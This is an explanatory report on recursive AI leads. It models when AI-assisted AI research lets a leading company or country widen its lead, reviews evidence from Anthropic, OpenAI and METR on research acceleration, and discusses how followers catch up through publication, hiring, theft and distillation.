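# Recursive AI leads and the concentration of economic and geopolitical power

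## What is a recursive lead, and how does it differ from a better product?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. A company or country that is ahead in AI may therefore have both better systems today and a faster way to build their successors. In a *recursive lead*, the AI of the actor in front contributes materially to building its next AI, so the lead can affect the speed of further progress. The actor in front is the *leader* and the actor behind it is the *follower*; either may be a company, a country or a bloc of countries. Some strategists and AI companies think such a lead could grow into economic, military or political dominance. Others expect the technology to spread and the followers to catch up.

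Picture two firms with a common rival. One firm sells a product 20 per cent better than the rival's. The other firm's product is no better than the rival's, but its researchers work 20 per cent faster. The rival brings out a new generation every year, and each generation is half as good again as the one before. If the rival's first product scores 100, the three products develop like this:

| | Rival | Firm with the better product | Firm with the faster research |
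|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Year 5 | 759 | 911 | 1,139 |
| Year 10 | 5,767 | 6,920 | 12,975 |

The firm with the better product stays 20 per cent ahead for all ten years, and its rival always needs between five and six months to reach the firm's current level. The gap in points grows from 20 to more than 1,100, but only because both products improve in proportion. The firm with the faster research trails for a little over two years and then pulls ahead. By year five its researchers have finished six generations to the rival's five. By year ten its product is more than twice as good as the rival's, and the rival is two years behind.

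A better product puts a firm ahead of its rivals at a given time, while faster research lets it keep improving its products faster than they can. If a rival steals the current design, it catches up for good with a firm that has only a better product, but it soon falls behind a firm with faster research, which will develop a better design.

Neither firm has a recursive lead yet, because the quality of its product doesn't affect the speed of its research. That changes if the product does some of the research, but the lead can then either grow or shrink. If each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a tenth, a firm that starts 20 per cent ahead is about 45 per cent ahead after five years. If improvements instead get harder to find faster than the AI's help can make up for, so that each generation takes a tenth longer than the last, the same firm's lead shrinks to about 13 per cent.

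### Ordinary products reinforce themselves too

A small early lead can also grow into a large one in industries other than AI. An aircraft maker that has built a thousand planes builds the next one more cheaply than a maker that has built ten, which economists call learning by doing. A big factory spreads its fixed costs over more units (economies of scale). A messaging service is worth more to each user when more people use it (network effects). This year's profit also pays for next year's research.

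Research also builds on its own results. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a feedback loop as a case where today's outputs become tomorrow's inputs, and notes that most technologies arguably have one. These loops have usually been weak. In the historical estimates the paper cites, from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent larger stock of technology raises the flow of new improvements by well under 1 per cent, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort from outside the loop.

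A capable AI system adds research labour directly. Profit from an ordinary product can hire more researchers, but training them takes years, and network effects bring in customers but not, by themselves, discoveries. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, people and AI together raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given ability. Higher efficiency makes the next AI more capable, and that AI is then used to raise efficiency further. A more capable AI also brings in revenue that buys chips and data, as in the ordinary loop between profit and investment. At present, though, outside investors pay for most of what the laboratories spend, so this second loop depends more on what investors expect than on what customers have paid.

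A company can also have a recursive lead without having customers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that researchers often work with new models before the public can. A company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automating research matters enough to its competitive position. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve quickly at narrow research tasks without improving much at the broader tasks that people pay for. A firm could then have a large recursive lead but a fairly ordinary product.

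A firm can also have a better product but give away much of its rate advantage by selling its best research assistant to everyone, including rivals. It then keeps only the advantage its own staff get from using the assistant before release, or from using versions it does not sell.

Toner and colleagues note that some observers find the use of AI tools in research rather mundane, comparing it to the use of modern programming languages or the spreadsheet. Programmers have indeed used software to write better software for decades. AI tools differ from these earlier tools in degree, and the size of the difference depends on how much of the research AI can take over.

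### How AI research is done, and what AI does in it

Research at an AI company starts with an idea, for instance that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Engineers turn the idea into code and run experiments, often by training small models with and without the change and comparing them. Successful ideas go into a large training run, the long computation that produces the new model, and staff then test that model. Nearly every step after the idea requires *compute*, the computing power that companies use to train AI, run it and try out new methods. Most of it goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the research compute of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went into final training runs in 2024.

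Toner and colleagues arrange these tasks as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then running experiments and having ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. AI has been taking on these tasks from the bottom up.

The most complete figures among these sources come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is therefore reporting on its own product. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity.

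Anthropic tests how well each new model can run experiments by giving it the same exercise, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, and the 52-fold result does not mean that real training runs go 52 times faster.

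AI also helps produce training material. Toner and colleagues describe an employee who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, and companies use AI on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. AI also helps fix faults during training runs. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, which the company estimates would normally have taken two to three days.

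Ideas are harder to judge. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. In a longer test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of a measured performance gap, compared with the 23 per cent two human researchers had closed in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

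So AI is strong when someone else has set the goal, and weaker at choosing goals. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also think it is unclear how much AI is speeding up the field, because companies do not report on this systematically. One hint of how much companies value the help is OpenAI's statement in July 2026, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

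### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the usual name for the feedback, but people use the term for very different things. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues complain that this could include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but limit it to AI systems that begin contributing to their own improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines it more strictly, requiring that a system make itself meaningfully more capable and then use the improved version to make further improvements.

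Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. By that standard, the company wrote in June, "We are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and had called that RSI. Both statements can be true because they describe different things. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records the labels Clark has since given them. "Maximalist" RSI is an AI designing its successor alone, and "prosaic" RSI is a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity.

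Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make a similar distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which surveys some 1,250 technical papers from 2024 to 2026. They separate bounded self-refinement, which is already industrial practice, from open-ended RSI. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, by contrast, describes a process in which researchers combine many specialised tools, each automating a piece of the work, and no single machine rewrites itself.

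The broad sense, in which the capabilities of AI systems help to make better ones, is the useful one for questions about leads. A company could begin improving its AI much faster than its rivals long before it stopped needing human researchers. A recursive lead does not need to reach the end point that the strict sense describes, and it may never do so.

### From Good to Bostrom

The argument is much older than the companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

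The weak point is "unquestionably". A machine may well be able to design a better one, but each improvement could still be smaller or harder to achieve than the last. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes later attempts to supply the missing premise. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done much to popularise the term RSI, treated the problem as an economic one about returns, asking how much more intelligence results from reinvesting intelligence.

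Good saw the contest as one between machines and humanity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) still saw it that way, describing a chain of events leading to systems far beyond "biological humanity as a whole". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom also devoted a chapter to the contest among the builders, asking whether the leading project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, his term for superiority great enough for complete world domination.

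### The chain of claims

People who fear a recursive lead and people who seek one now make much the same argument, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI does most or all of the work of AI research, progress compounds and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so the first actor to reach that point turns even a small lead into one that nobody can overtake. The argument depends on five claims.

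1. *AI speeds up AI research.* This has to hold for progress as a whole. Faster coding is not enough if the work then piles up at some other step.
2. *The gap widens.* As the worked example showed, a leader can use its AI for research and still see its edge shrink.
3. *Followers fail to close it.* The leader's technology must not reach them quickly by *diffusion*, which covers trade, publication, copying, hiring and theft. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom warned that sharing source code and science could tighten the competition, which is to say that it could shrink leads.
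4. *The leader converts the gap into power.* Better AI has to become market control, military strength or political influence, and much of that takes factories, soldiers, customers or voters.
5. *The result lasts.* An advantage that rivals can undo within a few years is a different thing from a permanent order.

The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as the point on which people who expect dominance disagree with those who expect human extinction, since both groups largely agree about the pace of progress.

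Each claim could be true while the next is false. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a 33% chance. But even if only the last claim is false, a great deal of harm could follow, because a state that held overwhelming military superiority for just three years could use it in that time.

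## When does a lead in AI research grow by itself?

The example of the two firms showed that a lead can grow or shrink when AI does some of the research, but its numbers were invented. Cunningham and colleagues instead use quantities that AI companies could measure, and make a first attempt at estimating them.

### The feedback loop

The main quantity in their model is algorithmic efficiency, which triples if a new training method lets a company build an equally capable AI with a third of the compute. One rough gauge is the time needed to train an AI that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

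Higher efficiency speeds up research by making AI more capable, but it also has a direct effect. Past discoveries can make new ones easier to find, because researchers build on them, or harder, because the easy ones are gone. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the others stay fixed. The model needs these:

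- *s*, the self-feedback: the change in the flow of new improvements when algorithmic efficiency is 1 per cent higher and AI's contribution stays the same.
- *c*: the change in AI capability when algorithmic efficiency is 1 per cent higher.
- *r*: the change in the flow of new improvements when AI is 1 per cent more capable.

Together they give the total effect of higher efficiency on the flow of new improvements:

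total elasticity = *s* + (*c* × *r*)

The product *c* × *r* measures the strength of the core loop, which runs from algorithms to AI capability and back to algorithms. Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability brings 0.6 per cent more improvements. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If *s* is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

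If the total is exactly 1, a 1 per cent larger stock of technology brings a 1 per cent larger flow of improvements, so efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Below 1, the flow rises by less than 1 per cent and growth slows down. Above 1, growth speeds up even if the company never adds another researcher or chip. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take in each case if the first takes eight months, roughly the pace when efficiency triples every year.

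| Total elasticity | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |

If the total elasticity stayed at 1.2 forever, an endless series of doublings would fit into a little over five years. Some economists use "intelligence explosion" in this strict sense, to mean that capability reaches infinity in finite time. Nothing real does that, so the elasticity would have to fall at some point. But even a few years above 1 would make AI far more capable.

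Ordinary technologies have only *s*, which historical studies put well below 1. AI research therefore accelerates by itself only if the core loop is strong enough to close the gap between *s* and 1. Even full automation would not guarantee that, because improvements could still get harder to find.

### Why the same head start can mean a bigger gap

Suppose two companies go through this process, and the follower is six months behind the leader but identical in every other way, with as many researchers, as much compute and equally useful AI at each stage. It then reaches each stage exactly six months after the leader. The calendar lead, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, stays at six months whatever the total elasticity is.

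A constant six-month lead becomes a larger capability gap as research speeds up. Suppose the leader builds an AI that doubles its pace of research. Over the next six months it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, while the follower continues at the old pace. The follower then builds an equally good AI and doubles its own pace. It is still six months behind, but catching up would now take a year at the old pace. With a total elasticity above 1, this keeps happening, and the gap grows even if the leader does nothing to hold the follower back. At 1, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same, and below 1 it shrinks.

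If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between leader and follower is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a six-month lead it comes to this:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The calculation assumes that the follower speeds up at the same stage as the leader did. A follower with much less compute might not, and its lag in calendar time would then grow too. Copying and theft could shorten the lag, perhaps more so as AI gets better at both. The calculation also assumes that capability can be measured in units that double, but capability has no natural unit. An AI that is 64 times as capable on one scale may be only a few times as capable on another, and neither number measures how much more it can do in a laboratory or on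 a battlefield.

The gap closes again if progress reaches a ceiling. Suppose capability doubles every month until it hits a fixed limit. A leader six months ahead is 64 times as capable as the follower when it reaches that limit. The ratio then halves every month until the two are level six months later. A gradual slowdown also closes the gap, but less abruptly. The leader has its huge advantage for only a few months, so the danger depends partly on what it could do in that time.

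### Where the loop could weaken

The elasticities may change as AI improves. Research takes several inputs, and AI supplies only some of them. If an input is essential and its supply doesn't grow, adding more of the others helps less and less.

Human labour is the most familiar bottleneck. AI may write code well but lack what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The general principle is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a process gets when one part of it speeds up. If AI did 80 per cent of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic already can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. This bottleneck may last only until AI can do the reviewing too, but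 then the next-slowest step becomes the bottleneck.

Experiments need compute. A company with ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips would have a long queue of untested ideas. This would matter less if better thinking could replace experiments, for instance by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can substitute for compute from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

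AI systems that do research also need *inference compute*, the computing power that runs a model after training. Some direct evidence of what it can achieve comes from a contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. Judging from interviews with contributors, a 1 per cent speed-up costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents find their first improvements for less, but then run out, and their results roughly level off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham compares them to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit they can reach. If AI research in general is like this contest, a leader can't keep speeding up its research just by running more copies of its model.

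Training compute could also limit progress by making better algorithms less useful. Gundlach and colleagues, in another study the paper cites, found that algorithmic efficiency has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Many better algorithms may therefore be of little use without bigger training runs. Companies have made their runs four to five times larger each year since 2010, but electricity supply, funding and local opposition could slow that growth. Another possible explanation for the finding is that researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for different methods.

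Finally, much of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better data. Filtering out bad training text probably gives a gain only once, but companies can keep adding new practice problems, and AI can help write them. Some researchers expect data to become a bottleneck, but Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the same data, which would ease that bottleneck.

These limits can also cause progress to speed up only temporarily. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. A company's progress might accelerate for a year, then slow once there was little left to improve in the process AI was good at.

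None of this evidence is strong enough to rule out a long acceleration. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that they don't find the case for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming.

### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out which side of 1 the industry is on. They rearrange the condition into a product that has to exceed 1:

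return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. The last term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's combination of many test scores into a single scale. Doubling a model's training compute has tended to add about 4.5 points to its score, or 6.5 in the units of the formula. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, the middle term must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

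Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The best available guess is that each extra point makes engineers about 9 per cent more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

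This calculation seems to put AI research well below the threshold, but it is very fragile. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point figure is for Opus 4.8. Staff reported only on their own tasks, but research also needs compute. Surveys like this are also poor at measuring productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to the small sample and the framing of the company's staff survey. It also noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. These problems suggest that the true average is below 9 per cent.

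But an average can hide a rising trend. AI might have contributed almost nothing per point in early 2025 and more than 15 per cent per point by the end. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing.

The 15 per cent is no firmer than the 9. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates range widely. Putting other estimates from the paper into the same formula, with research effort still tripling each year, gives these thresholds:

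| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs) | 18 per cent |
| 3 times (the estimate that the paper uses) | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) | 13 per cent |
| 10 times (Ho) | 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent is already enough. The last row isn't evidence that the threshold has been crossed, because some estimates cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. But a difference between 9 and 15 means little when one uncertain input can move the threshold from 18 to 7.

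There is almost no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI for their own research, and little on how much compute has gone into models since 2024, though the companies have better numbers internally. The two authors writing for METR call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### What has happened inside the companies

The most important new evidence, which came out in November 2026, is METR's eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of compute use and about 15 interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that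 faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

This is much more than many people expected. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and skilled forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple by 2029. As recently as September 2026, according to thezvi, Anthropic's published estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The change since then comes partly from counting models that Anthropic had not released. Judging only by its public models, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed.

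METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the following 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its final view.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public, and claims of accelerating progress could help the sale.

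The figure of 1.9 also depends on tests. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that such tests favour problems with answers a computer can check, and that companies now train their models on this kind of problem. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". AI could be improving twice as fast at those tasks but no faster than usual at choosing research questions.

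Even if progress has doubled in speed, it may not be self-sustaining. The model holds the number of researchers and chips constant, but companies have been giving AI research agents much more compute. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the average OpenAI researcher in October ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. If a similar increase explains much of the speed-up at Anthropic, progress could level off when the company runs short of chips for its agents. Published data can't separate the effect of added compute from that of a real feedback loop.

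Anthropic's staff report a much bigger gain from AI than the test scores show. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the pace of progress has only doubled, staff may be exaggerating, they may be much faster at work that matters less, or bottlenecks may be limiting the overall gain. For example, if AI made 55 per cent of research 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, research overall would go twice as fast.

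In the calibration, a doubling in productivity from Mythos 5 to the newer model meets the 15 per cent condition if the newer model scores less than about five index points higher. The numbers come from informal polls and interviews, so this is a reason to want better measurements and doesn't show that the threshold has been passed.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

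### How much of the research AI can do alone

For now, AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. According to Anthropic's automation index, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of data is weak support for that extrapolation, particularly since the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest.

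OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More detailed figures that OpenAI published in November make the intern look rather unreliable. Infobae reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

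The averages also cover very different kinds of work. Without help, agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of assignments to launch them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The amount of work OpenAI hands to agents is also a poor guide to how many researchers it could do without, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observed of an earlier figure.

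Ideas still come mostly from people, though that may be starting to change. For the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the same researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Several complained that agents produce poor work that needs close checking, while one had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

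Outsiders have run few tests, and the results are less flattering. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents handled the engineering, but Salvaggio reports that they did badly at almost everything else. They failed to choose useful hypotheses or decide what evidence would answer the question, and they carried on with approaches that had clearly failed. The test was small and used older models than the ones METR examined inside Anthropic, so it is better evidence of which skills are missing than of how long they will stay missing. AI has improved quickly at reproducing existing research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, Anthropic reports that the success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly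 100 per cent fifteen months later.

A November 2026 experiment comes closer to the popular picture of a machine rewriting itself. Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere let a model edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's score on a set of maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session began again from the original weights, so gains did not build on one another and there was no self-reinforcing loop. Smaller versions of the model either made no changes or broke themselves. No outside group had repeated the result.

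A lead depends on how fast one company's research moves compared with another's, and METR examined only Anthropic. OpenAI clearly uses AI heavily too, and *2027*, from the personal newsletter therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive said in October that AI was already speeding up the training of Google's models. At its new pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six months as it previously made in eleven. A follower still moving at Anthropic's old pace would need eleven months to match that progress, while one that had sped up just as much would need six.

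## What lets followers catch up?

A follower can learn what the leader discovered by reading its publications, hiring its staff or copying its products, and so skip most of the experiments that failed.

Britain tried to keep other countries from catching up during the Industrial Revolution. From 1718 the law punished people who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the machines largely from memory. The machines were spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. Other people smuggled out drawings and machine parts, and British machine makers wanted to sell abroad. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports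 in 1843.

Although the laws failed, Britain remained the world's largest manufacturer until late in the nineteenth century. A rival that had copied a spinning machine still needed coal, capital, trained workers and customers. AI methods may be just as hard to keep secret, in which case a lead will last only if followers lack something they can't copy, most likely compute.

### How methods leak

Publication is the most open channel through which followers learn from leaders. AI researchers still publish papers, and companies usually describe each new model in a document called a model card. Even a sparse description can be enough for followers to come close to reproducing a system. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the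 GPTs* (2026).

Followers also benefit from learning that something is possible. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its rivals then knew that the idea worked and only had to find out how, and several had reasoning models of their own within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with roughly a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses OpenAI used for o1.

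Some secrets come out without being leaked. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange secret messages, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) call such a discovery a technological secret. These secrets concern how the world works, so a clever enough person or AI can find them without stealing anything.

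People who change jobs take knowledge with them. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes companies luring away rivals' top researchers and debriefing them for technical secrets. But richer companies can outbid poorer ones. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. The leader may therefore gain as many ideas from staff moves as it loses.

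Spies can steal a model's weights or the methods used to build it. A thief needs only chips to run stolen weights, but would still have to train a model using stolen methods. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both and still stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Governments could tighten security, but the group expects this to slow research. Many researchers would quit if their company moved them to a secure military base and banned phones.

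### Copying what the model can do

In *distillation*, a follower collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Distillation doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil the model R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

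Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. The smallest model distilled from R1 has about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1. It scored 84 per cent on a standard maths test, compared with R1's 97 per cent. On a harder maths competition it scored 29 per cent to R1's 80, and on graduate-level science questions it scored 34 per cent to R1's 72.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill. Distilled models may do better on tests than in ordinary use. To make a model that reasons well in many settings, a follower probably still has to train it by trial and error, which takes compute and a large supply of practice problems.

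Open-weight models are easier to build on because anyone can download, modify and run them, and the developer can't take the weights back. But the leader can study open models too, and it doesn't have to release its own. Companies also change their policies on openness. Meta's chief executive called open models "the path forward" in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek released R1 openly.

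### Using the leader's AI to build the next one

A recursive lead gives followers another shortcut, because the leader's product can do research. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the 2025 attempt to measure how well research labour can replace compute, gives an example. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having developed GPT-7 or GPT-8 itself.

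Suppose the research for each generation costs $10 billion, and OpenAI has spent $30 billion by the time GPT-8 is ready. Developing GPT-9 would bring its total to $40 billion. A follower that uses GPT-8 to develop its own equivalent of GPT-9 would spend $10 billion plus the fees for using GPT-8. If it finished before OpenAI, it would take the lead for about a quarter of what OpenAI spent.

Catching up is probably harder than that. GPT-8 can write code and run experiments, but it doesn't come with OpenAI's training data, software or chips, and it may not know how OpenAI trained it. A follower whose own methods are at the level of GPT-6 still has to rediscover two generations of improvements, even if GPT-8 makes that much easier. OpenAI can also use GPT-8 before anyone else. If it waits three months before releasing the model, the follower starts three months late with the same assistant, and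 needs more compute or better ideas to overtake. The example is therefore more convincing about how a follower stays close with few resources than about how it gets ahead.

The leader can also limit how much its models help followers. It can forbid customers to use its model to build competing ones, but this is hard to enforce when a rival's requests for code look much like anyone else's. Keeping the best model in house works better. If OpenAI uses GPT-8 itself and sells only GPT-7, the model a follower buys to help with its research is always a generation behind. OpenAI could also sell narrow tools instead of a general model, or limit how much outsiders can run, since automated research needs a lot of compute. It already hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models, which makes them harder to distil.

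Withholding a model costs the leader revenue it could have spent on chips. It also does little good if a second company sells an equally capable model. Withholding is therefore more effective for a company with a long lead than for one of several closely matched companies.

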